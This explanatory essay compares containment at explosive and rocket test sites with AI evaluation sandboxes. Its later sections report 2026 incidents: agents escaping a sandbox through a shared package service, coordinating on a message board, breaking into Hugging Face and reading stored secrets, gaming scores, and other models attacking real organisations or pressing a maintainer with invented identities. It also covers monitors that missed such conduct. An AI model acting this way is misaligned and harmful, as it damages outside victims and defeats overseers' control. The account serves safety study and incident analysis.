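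In May 2003, four workers began sweeping a chamber whose floor had dry patches between puddles. The air around three of them contained far more beryllium than the legal limit of 2 micrograms per cubic meter, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Insufficient Water Leads to Elevated Airborne Concentrations of Beryllium During Decontamination* (2003). Their respirators kept what they breathed within the limit. The laboratory changed its procedure to require crews to wet the chamber thoroughly first. Under the original plan for the facility, staff sample the air and surfaces after cleaning, clean again if necessary, and use the measurements to decide when people can work there without protection.

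### The leak of June 2021

On June 10, 2021, operators fired several experiments in the chamber at once. The explosion seemed normal and the instruments returned data. Then people heard a whistle that grew louder, like a kettle or a jet engine, followed by a pop. Smoke came up through a cable hole in the floor of an instrument room and, one worker recalled, traveled faster than the workers did.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Root Cause Analysis of B801 Event* (2023) concludes that material in the chamber kept burning after the explosion. The pressure passed 50 psi, the highest the gauge could read, although the chamber's limit was 32 psi. The upper part of the room got hot enough to melt aluminum. The investigators tested possible fuels on a small scale, including foam and 3D-printed plastic, but could not settle on one cause. They calculated that the pressure could in theory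 have reached 170 psi. They attributed the lower pressure in large part to leakage, which endangered the staff but may have protected the building.

Hardly any of the people the investigators interviewed knew the chamber's pressure limit, though nearly all knew how much explosive it could take. The pressure limit was missing from the safety plan and the operators' training, and the investigators needed weeks to find the final design document that gave it. A shot in 2014 had exceeded the limit, apparently without any follow-up. In 2017 another shot, nicknamed "Monster", had leaked contamination into the camera room while nobody was there.

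The review before the 2021 shot had not included a chemist. Crews used to fire one experiment at a time but had begun combining them, and some staff felt pressure to catch up after the pandemic. Part of the main seal was more than ten years old. The laboratory had no schedule for inspecting it, although the Department of Energy's explosives standard requires regular inspections.

This bears on letting an AI developer run one experiment after another within approved limits. At Livermore, the limit that everybody watched was easy to measure and had worked for 20 years, but the danger came from something it did not measure. Similarly, a limit on an AI run's computing power would not reflect which tools and passwords the model had.

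The 33 people in the building got out quickly. Several said afterward that the instrument room had held too many people, some of them only observers. Re-entry was harder to organize because the respirators were inside the contaminated building and the laboratory's radiation detectors were in a truck in the area that the fire department had closed. The fire department kept command until about 9:30 that night, then returned it to the facility's staff, who treated every room as contaminated when they went in. Screening found no radioactive contamination on anyone, but the site had no quick way to test for beryllium.

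Tri-Valley CAREs, a local watchdog group that sued to obtain the documents, reports in *Contained Firing Facility Accident at Livermore Lab* that tests later found beryllium in several rooms and higher than normal radiation levels in two. The chamber was out of use for many months.

The investigators made 64 recommendations. Before each shot, staff should now add up everything in the chamber that could explode, react or burn, and estimate the resulting pressure. If the estimate is above half the chamber's rating, combustion specialists should carry out a review. The investigators also suggested filling the chamber with nitrogen so that nothing could burn, though that would create other dangers.

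### Shots that are too big for the chamber

Shots close to the X-ray port can't go up to 60 kg; the model tests treated the equivalent of about 35 kg as the full load there. Larger shots have to take place outdoors, and the laboratory kept an open-air firing table at another building (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, *Technical Basis Document for S300 Firing Facilities Waste Identification and Characterization*). In 2017 the government proposed raising the firing table's limit to 1,000 pounds a day, more than seven times what the chamber can hold, according to an objection by the Cease Fire Campaign (2017).

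Tri-Valley CAREs understood that the chamber was operating again when it published its account. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Site 300 Experimental Test Site* describes the chamber as the world's largest indoor firing facility, still with a 60 kg limit.

### A roof designed to give way

The Livermore investigators doubted that strengthening every seal would help, because a chamber that held more pressure might suffer worse damage when it failed. They wanted engineers to work out where the chamber should fail and, above all, to keep any leak away from people. Weapons engineers had taken that approach in the 1950s at the Pantex plant in Texas, where the United States assembles and dismantles its nuclear weapons.

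The most dangerous step in assembling a weapon is joining the explosive to the plutonium. An accidental explosion would scatter plutonium dust, which is most harmful when inhaled and remains dangerous for thousands of years. Pantex does this work in round concrete rooms called Gravel Gerties. *A Review* (Sharirli and Rose, 1998) describes a room 34 feet across with a thick layer of gravel overhead, held up by a net of bridge cables. In an explosion, the roof rises and lets the gas out through the gravel, which traps most of the dust.

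The cell is designed to protect people outside it from the detonation of 423 pounds of high explosive, more than three times Livermore's limit. Nobody inside the cell would survive an explosion that size.

Engineers tested the idea at full scale in Nevada, using uranium in place of plutonium. In 1957 they set off 550 pounds of TNT with the entrance door open and measured about a quarter of the fallout the same explosion would have caused outdoors. They repeated the test with a blast door closed and reported no "significant" release. But they measured only the dust that settled on trays, not the fine particles that stay in the air and reach the lungs.

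In 1982 another team measured those particles. It exploded 423 pounds of explosive around 8 kg of uranium and sampled the air inside the cell and, with instruments hung from barrage balloons, in the cloud above. The roof relieved the gas pressure in about a second, and only 0.3% of the breathable dust escaped. Releasing that much to save the structure is acceptable because the harm from plutonium dust depends on how much escapes.

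The gravel roofs need upkeep because they deteriorate even without an accident. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Assessment of the Pantex Plant Gravel Gerties Aging Management* (2018) examined their condition as they aged. Livermore's main seal had not received this kind of inspection.

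## Rocket engine tests that ended in explosions

A rocket engine is hard to test in a sealed chamber like Livermore's because its exhaust must be vented. Engineers rely more on controls that prevent a test from starting in unsafe conditions, and on keeping people away in case the engine explodes anyway. Since 2023, at least four rockets or rocket motors have exploded on the ground without injuring anyone, although their builders had not foreseen the faults. In 2007, an explosion killed three people during a test that involved no planned ignition.

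### A small cell at a university

In *Design, Commissioning and Control System of a Hybrid Rocket Test Cell*, Wilkinson, Hart and colleagues describe a cell at the University of Hertfordshire in England that had been used for more than 60 firings by 2010. It tests hybrid rockets, which burn a solid fuel with a separate oxidizer, in this case nitrous oxide, and can also test ordinary solid-fuel motors. The cell is a steel box 3 meters long, 2 wide and 3 high, built for motors with up to 5 kilonewtons (1,100 pounds) of thrust. It cost about £50,000, not counting the university staff's work.

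The test cell stands inside an aerodynamics laboratory, next to a service road with a lot of foot traffic, so the team had to deal with noise and fumes as well as explosions. Sound-absorbing walls make the firings so quiet that most passers-by don't notice them. A fan changes the air about every ten seconds and blows the exhaust out above the roof. The cell has no windows, and the operators watch on a screen.

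The shortage of space made explosions harder to plan for. The motor, the door and the control panel are in a straight line, and a bad enough explosion could burst the door latch, so the team decided to fit the test stands with a thick plate as a blast shield. Another plate protects the ceiling, because a hybrid motor with a built-in tank should fail by throwing off its two ends if the pressure gets too high, and when the motor stands upright, one end goes straight up.

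The control panel works only with a key. There is only one, and whoever sets up the motor has to take it into the cell. It is attached to a paddle six inches across so that nobody walks off with it. The operator then connects the igniter as though it were about to go off, at arm's length, with eyes averted and out of the path of the exhaust.

Once everyone is out, the panel works only if the door is closed and the ventilation has power. If the motor has its own tank, the operator fills it by remote control, watching the tank's vent on a camera to see when it is full. The operator fires the motor by pressing two stiff buttons at once, which do nothing while the tank is filling or emptying. If the operator calls off the firing, a switch empties the tank and prevents refilling while it drains. An emergency button cuts all power to the panel but would not put out a solid motor that was already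 burning.

The rule for clearing the laboratory depends on total impulse, which is thrust multiplied by burn time. Above 2,500 newton-seconds (for example, 500 newtons for five seconds), anyone not involved in the test has to leave, and everyone else must stand at the control panel, behind the shield. The cell can take motors with eight times that impulse. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge that total impulse is only a rough guide to an explosion's severity. They considered a rule that also accounted for thrust and motor type, but it would have been harder to apply, and nobody knew how those factors related to the damage.

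The controls also had faults. While testing the wiring before installation, the team found that closing one relay could switch on a device that was supposed to stay off, and they fixed this by adding diodes. The ventilation fan at first ran backward because an electrician had connected it wrongly. The safety interlock would not have caught this, because it checks only that the fan has power. Operators know the fan is running because they can hear it. An AI sandbox could have the same weakness if its software checked that a network filter was on but not that it blocked anything.

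### Shutting down without waiting for a person

The Hertfordshire cell relies on a person to notice trouble and press the button. Stands for large engines usually also have automatic limits, called redlines. Before the test, engineers choose the highest or lowest safe value for readings such as combustion pressure, pump speed or bearing temperature. During the test, a computer compares each sensor reading with its limit many times a second. If a reading crosses the limit, the computer closes the propellant valves in a set order, with no action from an operator. NASA adapted its redline software to build the control system for its explosion tests at Eglin.

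Engineers have to use judgment in choosing the shutdown limits, because a limit too close to normal running will stop good tests and one too far from it will trigger the shutdown too late. A single broken sensor can also trigger a shutdown, so engineers often require two sensors to agree, or a reading to stay past the limit for a moment, though either precaution delays the shutdown.

Even a well-chosen limit helps only if there is some warning and some way to stop. In two Japanese accidents, there was warning but no way to stop. On July 14, 2023, a second-stage motor for the Epsilon S, a small satellite launcher, exploded about 50 seconds into a test at Noshiro in northern Japan. Officials had no reports of injuries. The explosion destroyed the test facility, according to *Space agency halts Epsilon rocket test after 'boom,' fireball*. That October, Japan's science ministry said the space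 agency JAXA was still looking for the cause (MEXT, 2023). JAXA eventually traced it to melted igniter parts.

JAXA addressed the igniter problem and tried again on November 26, 2024, on the southern island of Tanegashima. The motor exploded 49 seconds into a planned two-minute test. China Daily (2024) reported that nobody was hurt and the fire was out within an hour, but the explosion damaged the facility. Repairs would take several months, according to KSTP's *The engine of Japan's flagship new small rocket explodes during a test*.

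This time the debris showed no sign of melted igniter parts. The Japan Times (2024) reports that the pressure in the motor began to rise abnormally about 20 seconds after ignition, nearly half a minute before the explosion. Hot gas started leaking from the back of the motor only 0.3 seconds before the explosion.

On a liquid-fuel engine, a pressure limit could have triggered a shutdown at that first sign, with plenty of time left. But the Epsilon motor burns solid propellant, in which the fuel and oxidizer are already mixed, so it has no valve to close and normally burns until the propellant is gone. The engineers could see from the sensors what was happening but had no way to prevent it, so people at the site were protected only by being away from the motor.

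An AI run is more like a liquid-fuel engine because a developer can usually halt it at once. An automatic limit on AI runs would be especially useful, since people were slow to notice some of the AI tests that reached outside systems in 2026.

### An explosion before the engines were lit

Ship 36, an upper stage of SpaceX's Starship rocket, exploded on a test stand in Texas on June 18, 2025. SpaceX had already fired one of the stage's engines that week. It was loading super-cold propellant to fire all six when the stage exploded, News 6 (2025) reported. The explosion started several fires and, according to *SpaceX completes investigation into recent Starship failures*, extensively damaged the equipment around the stand.

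SpaceX traced the explosion to a light, composite-wrapped tank of nitrogen gas in the nose. The tank had damage that the company's inspections had missed or could not have found. *On-Pad Explosion Deals Another Setback to Starship* quotes Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, who said in a preliminary account soon after the explosion that the tank had burst below its proof pressure, the pressure it must withstand in a test before use. If Musk was right, an automatic limit set at the proof pressure would not have triggered a shutdown.

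Afterward, SpaceX lowered the pressure in these vessels and tightened its inspections. Astronomy's *SpaceX dissects Starship issues ahead of Flight 10* also mentions a new way to screen for damage and a protective cover that helps to reveal it. These changes make the same failure less likely, but on the night, keeping people away from the site protected them. SpaceX said in a statement carried in Spaceflight Now's *Next Starship explodes on test stand* that it had kept an area around the site clear "throughout the operation" and that all its staff were safe. The clearance therefore covered the loading as well as the firing planned to follow.

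### How large a blast to plan for

Planners decide how much ground to clear by converting the propellant into an equivalent weight of TNT and then applying the distance formula. For liquid propellants, the conversion is the less reliable step, because it depends on how well the fuel and oxidizer mix before they ignite. If they ignite as soon as they touch, most of the propellant burns in a fireball and adds little to the blast.

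US military planners have allowed for this with simple fractions. They count liquid oxygen and kerosene on a test stand as 10% of their weight in TNT. For liquid oxygen and liquid hydrogen they use whichever of these is larger:

8 × W^(2/3) or 0.14 × W

W is the total weight of propellant in pounds. By this rule, 20,000 pounds of propellant count as about 5,900 pounds of TNT, or 29%. A million pounds count as 140,000 pounds of TNT, or 14%. The fraction falls as the weight grows because a smaller share of a large load is likely to mix before something ignites it.

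Even a good TNT-equivalent fraction overestimates the blast close to the explosion. Engineers collected measurements from about 25 full-scale tests and accidents and found that the blast near the rocket was much weaker than most TNT methods predict. The fragments were also fewer, larger and slower than a high explosive would have produced. A planner designing a wall close to the engine may therefore need different figures from one deciding where the public can stand.

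Starship and Blue Origin's New Glenn both burn methane, whose explosion hazard is harder to judge than that of kerosene or hydrogen. Liquid oxygen is cold enough to freeze kerosene, and liquid hydrogen is cold enough to freeze oxygen, which limits how well either pair can mix. Methane and oxygen are liquid at similar temperatures and dissolve in each other, forming a liquid that can detonate much like a conventional explosive. It is uncertain how much of this liquid would form in a real accident.

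In one series of tests, engineers filled balloons between 6 and 16 feet across with methane and oxygen gas and set them alight. Most burned at first and then detonated, even though only thin vinyl confined the gas. Tests with liquid methane and liquid oxygen followed at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, where a contractor set out to establish their TNT equivalence, according to the U.S. Army's *Rocket fuel test finds Dugway ideal*.

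NASA's tests at Eglin are the largest of the recent US tests. In the first four, the methane and oxygen stayed in separate compartments and a charge of C-4 blew up the whole tank. Later tests let the liquids mix in two ways that might happen in a real rocket, through a break in the wall between the two tanks or in the pipe that carries one propellant through the other's tank.

Aerospace America reported that NASA had set off 16 of these explosions by August 26, 2026, the largest with 9,000 kilograms of propellant, and planned to finish on September 16. Instruments were placed on the tanks and up to 240 meters away, and Brigham Young University students put microphones as far as 30 kilometers out. NASA told the magazine that new models are needed for methane because the existing ones are for hydrogen and kerosene, but it gave no TNT equivalence.

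The early findings NASA's contractors have described are about sound at long range. Kent Gee, the physicist in charge of the microphones, found that wind, temperature, humidity and hills changed the strength of the pressure waves, and that trees and ground cover absorbed more sound than he had expected. These findings will help predict noise and broken windows in towns. They do not show how much of a rocket's methane would explode. A big rocket carries millions of pounds of propellant, more than a hundred times as much as the largest test used. The fraction that explodes can change with size, an assumption built into the hydrogen rule, so planners will still have to extrapolate from the tests.

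### New Glenn

While the tests were under way, a full-scale methane rocket exploded on its launch pad at Cape Canaveral, Florida. On May 28, 2026, Blue Origin was firing the engines of the rocket, a New Glenn, ahead of a satellite launch. Dunn (2026) reported that the blast shook nearby homes but hurt nobody.

The Space Force, which runs the launch range, had cleared a circle around the pad. It sets the circle's size based on the amount of fuel, the wind and other factors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Blue Origin Rocket Explosion the Largest Ever at Cape Canaveral*. FOX 10 Phoenix's *What's next for Blue Origin* gives the diameter as 7,174 feet, which puts the edge 3,587 feet from the pad. It reports this figure alongside an assumption of 100% TNT, meaning that planners treated every pound of propellant as a pound of TNT.

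The real explosion was far smaller than that. Researchers led by Elizabeth Silber of Sandia National Laboratories studied its very low-frequency sound, which reached at least 36 listening stations, including one more than 1,000 miles away in Texas. They estimated that the explosion was equal to 144 US tons of TNT and that only 3% to 6% of the propellant contributed to the initial blast, according to Live Science's *Blue Origin rocket explosion sent sound waves 1,000 miles across the US*. The rest burned more slowly in the fireball and plume.

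For an explosion of that size, the edge of the cleared zone was at about K54, where the overpressure would have been a little under 0.9 psi, enough to break windows. The blast damaged other buildings at the station, and debris landed as far as half a mile (2,640 feet) from the pad, according to the Miami Herald.

The 100% assumption was useful, although it looks wasteful next to 3% to 6%. Distance depends on the cube root of the weight, so using 10% instead would have cut the radius by a little more than half, to about 1,670 feet. Some of the debris fell well beyond that, so planners would have needed a separate allowance for fragments. The pessimistic figure for the blast happened to cover both. The cube root also keeps the added distance fairly modest, since a tenfold overestimate of the weight little more than doubles the radius. An AI developer has no such formula, and nobody can say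 whether a tenfold error in judging a model's abilities would call for slightly stronger isolation or a completely different kind.

Blue Origin took more than two months to announce the cause of the New Glenn explosion. Its chief executive, Dave Limp, said in Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin identifies engine issue behind New Glenn explosion* (2026) that the failure began at the main oxygen valve of one of the seven engines. An automatic shutdown has to close this valve, among others, so the fault was in part of the equipment that would normally make the engine safe. The company is modifying the valve, including on engines it has supplied for another company's rocket, the Vulcan.

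The main loss was the damage to the pad, the only one Blue Origin has for New Glenn. As expected, the cleared zone did not protect it. Bower (2026), in *Blue Origin rebuilds tower at Cape Canaveral Space Force Base*, reports that five months later the company had rebuilt the tower that gives crews access to the rocket.

### The flow test at Mojave

Scaled Composites, an aircraft company in Mojave, California, was developing SpaceShipTwo, a rocket plane for space tourists. The plane's hybrid motor used nitrous oxide, like Hertfordshire's, but on a much larger scale. On July 26, 2007, staff ran a cold-flow test without fuel or an igniter, sending nitrous oxide from a tank through the motor's injector for about 15 seconds. The nitrous oxide exploded, and flying debris killed three employees and seriously injured three more.

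Nitrous oxide can break down into nitrogen and oxygen without any fuel, releasing heat that speeds up the reaction. In a closed tank, the pressure can rise until the tank bursts. Contamination or an unsuitable material inside the tank makes this more likely. Chemists knew about the reaction long before 2007, but the company said that nothing it had learned about nitrous oxide as a rocket oxidizer had suggested that such an accident was possible. Its founder, Burt Rutan, said the team had believed the test was safe.

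That belief affected where people stood. The victims had been watching from beside a chain-link fence, which could not stop debris. California's workplace safety agency cited Scaled Composites for failing to train workers properly about the dangers of nitrous oxide. The company said it would replace the tank's composite lining with metal, clean its equipment more thoroughly, and check that every material touching the nitrous oxide was compatible with it. It also planned to dilute the vapor in the tank with an inert gas to make it harder to set off.

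The accidents other than Mojave suggest that isolation can protect people even from hazards nobody has recognized. JAXA did not know that the igniter at Noshiro would melt, and its next motor exploded without any sign of the same fault. SpaceX did not know about the damaged nitrogen vessel, and New Glenn had flown three times before a valve destroyed one of the rockets. Nobody was hurt in any of these explosions because the people in charge had accepted that the hardware might explode for some reason and had kept everyone far enough away to be safe whatever the cause.

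The team at Mojave needed to accept that a large tank of nitrous oxide might explode while the motor was off, even if it could not predict the cause. Ship 36 also exploded while waiting to be fired, but SpaceX had cleared the area for propellant loading as well as for firing.

The Hertfordshire cell's interlocks cover filling as well as firing, so nobody should be inside while nitrous oxide flows into a motor. But when Wilkinson and colleagues considered allowing a nitrous oxide cylinder in the cell, the two main risks they listed were that heat would burst it and that fragments from an exploding motor would pierce it. Neither happened at Mojave three years earlier. They judged the first almost impossible and the second acceptable for a cylinder of thick, ductile steel, and the largest firing they report drew its nitrous oxide from a cylinder inside the cell. If the gas had broken down by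 itself, the steel walls and the blast shield would have given the operators some protection, although nobody had designed them for that.

Isolation can also fail when people know that something may explode but overlook one of the effects. At Livermore, the planners had not allowed for material that kept burning after the detonation.

Similarly, an AI developer that isolates a model on the assumption that its sandbox has a flaw doesn't have to guess which flaw the model will find, but it still has to decide what could get out and when. If it isolates the model only during tests it considers dangerous, it is judging that the other tests don't need isolation, as Scaled Composites did with the flow test.

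## AI tests in 2026 that reached outside systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had avoided the mistake made at Mojave by treating the test as dangerous and isolating it, but the barrier failed. In several other tests that year, agents attacked real organizations without having to get past a barrier, because somebody had left an internet connection on by mistake or allowed it on purpose.

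### What OpenAI was testing

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks based on real vulnerabilities in widely used software such as the Linux kernel. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and three other institutions designed it to measure whether an agent can turn a reported vulnerability into a working attack (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). An agent succeeds by retrieving a hidden piece of text called a flag. When the researchers published the test in May, the best model had solved 157 tasks.

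OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the incident to an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that also took part. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

For the test, OpenAI turned off the filters that normally stop its models from attempting high-risk hacking. It wanted to measure the models' full capabilities so that it could design suitable safeguards. Some agents were also allowed far more reasoning than OpenAI's customers get, and none had the standing instructions that OpenAI gives its products.

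OpenAI later found that instructions to stay within bounds, together with the software around its products, could make attacks on infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundred times rarer. The test could not have used the filters, because they would have blocked the tasks themselves. The instructions might have interfered much less, so OpenAI may have given up more protection than it needed to for the measurement.

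With those safeguards off, containment depended mainly on the sandbox, a separate isolated virtual computer for each run. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the network controls were meant to prevent uncontrolled outside connections, visits to forbidden destinations, and traffic that staff could not trace to a particular model. OpenAI also intended agents on different tasks to have no contact with one another. However, the agents needed software packages, and the shared internal service that supplied them linked the sandboxes to the internet. The agents got out through this service.

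### Ten weeks from the first message to the disclosure

On May 12, during a training run, an agent left a note on the shared service asking other agents for a file it needed. Other agents found the note and left their own, and the service gradually became a message board. By May 26, agents had used the service to reach the internet. Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the later security incident did not know about the board or understand what it meant.

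The next warning came on June 27, when a security tool detected scanning inside the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and found agents using the service to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists this decision among several missed chances. Livermore's staff had also carried on after early warnings.

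Late on July 4, the agents' traffic overloaded the service and took it down. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day and discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the service. The company took the service offline, canceled the agents' passwords, blocked the routes it knew about and built a replacement. Cyber tests resumed on July 7, and agents were on the internet again at 00:06 UTC on July 8. OpenAI had repaired the faults it had found, as JAXA did between its two Epsilon explosions, but in both cases something else went wrong.

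On July 10 an agent found that login details for 14 Hugging Face accounts were already exposed online, and shared them on a new message board. Agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on July 11. Over the next two days they ran commands on 41 servers, obtained some private data and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions in all and cut off access on July 13, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

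*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew who was responsible. Hugging Face announced the attack publicly on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the attackers had reached any of OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a security tool detected unusual activity on OpenAI's research systems, which OpenAI's own agents had been attacking. This alert, which did not involve Hugging Face, finally led OpenAI to the agents. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including login details for the sensors of OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. On July 20, OpenAI and Hugging Face compared findings and realized they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI disclosed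 its part in it on July 21.

### Why the agents kept going

The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason longer.

METR (2026), which investigated the agents' behavior with Redwood Research, another independent research group, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) states that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents refused to join, describing the attack as unethical in their written reasoning.

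Most of the agents already had the flag they needed, which was easy to work out from material online. But some had found a published description of ExploitGym's scoring, which also checks whether the agent used the intended vulnerability, so they kept looking for genuine solutions. OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not include that check, so the attack on Hugging Face did not improve the agents' scores.

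Training had probably made such behavior more likely. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that agents probed the systems around them more as the run went on. In another case, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software obtained the original, copied it, and received a high score, so training reinforced what it had done.

This gives test designers a rough equivalent of the charge weight. The force of an explosion doesn't depend on what engineers hope to learn from the test, but the pressure on OpenAI's sandbox grew with the difficulty of the tasks and the time agents had to work on them. A developer can limit both by removing tasks that nobody can solve and capping the agents' reasoning. The developer would then learn less about the model's upper limits, and nobody has worked out how much either change would reduce the risk.

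Much of this account relies on OpenAI's own statements. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, which leaves out the missed warnings of May and June. Redwood Research says that the investigators did not check the claims in OpenAI's report, and that the published version omits information they considered important. Jackson and Ford found these limits more alarming than the incident.

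### A warning that would have come a day earlier

OpenAI already had a system, called chain-of-thought monitoring, that might have caught the agents. A second AI model reads the reasoning an agent writes as it works and alerts staff to signs of misconduct. OpenAI used this monitoring on many of its training runs and on most of its employees' coding agents, but not on these evaluations. The company estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

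The estimate is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. It is also somewhat generous, because OpenAI had used hindsight from the incident to improve its monitors' ability to recognize this kind of behavior. A page in July would also not have been the first warning, since staff had seen the message board in May and again in June and had let the agents continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause a run if they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, which addresses that failure to act more directly than a better detector would.

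Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, was unimpressed, calling close attention to agents' logs "101 of agent monitoring" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

### Locking up the model and pausing training

An explosion destroys the charge, but OpenAI still had the research model, with copies of its weights in several places. The model's training had taught it to get around restrictions. By July 23 the company reported that it had shut down every run that used this family of models and had locked down the weights. It stopped all training and use of the model on July 25, then found and shut down one more version on July 29, ten days after the alert. The company moved the weights to restricted storage and removed the copies left elsewhere.

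OpenAI also interrupted work on other models, pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest ones it intended to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 26, while staff used smaller runs to check the behavior of models and the new safeguards.

Forlini describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety. The Hugging Face incident was only one of the reasons. OpenAI had also found early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. It told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident.

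### The case for separate machines

Critics have objected more to the design of the test than to the agents' behavior. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, argues from a security engineer's point of view that OpenAI ran hostile code in a sandbox that was not designed for it. The agents had separate sandboxes, but all of them could reach one shared component with network access. Designers of modern web browsers assume that an attacker will eventually get through the sandbox, and they limit what the attacker can do next. Horatau faults OpenAI for not making the same assumption.

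The strictest way to address this criticism is physical separation. OpenAI could have copied the necessary software onto a dedicated set of machines, then run ExploitGym there with no link to the internet or to the company's other systems. The agents would have had no network connection to Hugging Face, though they could still have cheated, and could have exchanged messages if they shared machines.

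OpenAI replies that it had tested and validated the sandbox. The agents got out by combining several unknown flaws in the package service, which a test for known flaws would not have found. Livermore's proof firings likewise missed a hazard that nobody had thought to test for.

Unknown flaws explain what happened in May better than what happened in July. By July 5 OpenAI knew that agents had taken control of the service and, from the June investigation, that they were using it to move through the network. It rebuilt the service, blocked certain routes, and restarted the tests with the link still in place. After July 20 it removed the service from its research sandboxes. It could have done that two weeks earlier, which would have delayed the tests but closed the route the agents used to reach Hugging Face.

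The critics have the stronger case for this test. ExploitGym rewards an agent for breaking into software, and OpenAI had left a piece of software between the agents and the internet. The same design would have been easier to defend for ordinary programming tasks.

### Anthropic's tests with the internet left on

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own cyber tests. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into real organizations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environment. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the machines had a working internet connection, even though the instructions told each model that it was in a simulation without one.

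The six runs made up three incidents, each with a different model:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** had to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. It had trouble reaching the fictional company, found the real one online, and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data.
- **Claude Mythos 5** put a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from that system to go further into the company's network.
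- **An unreleased research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

Anthropic began its review on July 23 and halted all its cyber tests that day. Two of the three victims had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and it was still trying to reach the third when it published its account.

The first search had missed some runs that also had internet access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then extended the search well beyond its cyber tests, to about 481 million records, and found nothing else as serious.

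At first Anthropic mostly blamed the setup, because a model told that everything around it is simulated may reasonably treat a real company as part of the exercise. Its later assessment was harsher. Researchers there edited the record of the incident to make it clearer that the internet was real, then restarted Mythos 5 from various points. It kept attacking until the evidence was unmistakable. The research model also usually continued its attack when restarted, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. In a simulated version of a faulty test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time.

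These results show that instructions are a poor substitute for a barrier when containing AI models. The models were told that they had no internet access, but they reached the internet anyway, and what they had been told gave them a reason to treat real victims as part of the test. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the machines had been cut off from the internet as both companies intended.

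Anthropic's findings also weaken OpenAI's case for monitoring. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run ends. They would have caught the other incidents they were tested on but missed the one with Mythos 5, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated led them to the same conclusion. Separate monitors that can block an action as it happens reliably caught this kind of behavior.

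### The same evaluator's tests for OpenAI and Meta

Irregular's environment also failed to contain models from other developers. On July 29, according to CyberScoop, OpenAI models being tested there reached the public internet because of a misconfiguration and exploited a real website. Anthropic had told Irregular about its own incidents two days earlier. Irregular told OpenAI that it had since fixed the problems and added safeguards, and that other laboratories had experienced related incidents in the same environment.

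Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) in early August that one of its models had broken into another organization during a test. It did not name the organization. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports Meta's explanation that Irregular had accidentally given the model internet access and that the model then exploited a vulnerability in an outside service. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 in a letter that questioned Meta's safeguards.

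Meta's case therefore belongs with Anthropic's, although some coverage grouped it with the escape at OpenAI. The incidents also show a risk of sharing an evaluator. Hiring a specialist gives a developer more varied and independent tests, but one mistake by the specialist can affect several developers at once, and each may assume that somebody else has checked the connection.

### Internet access allowed on purpose

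The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access in tests described in its *Incident Report*. It ran the same cyber challenge 122 times, using seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases vigilant people prevented harm that no technical barrier would have stopped.

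The sandbox separated the agents from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of it. The internet access made the test realistic and let agents download tools. AISI had judged the risk of this access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

AISI's instructions also contained some mistakes, which in a number of runs led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the task. This resembles OpenAI's unsolved tasks, but the mistakes only partly explain the behavior, because agents did the same thing in some runs where they had everything they needed.

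### The Kimi K3 report

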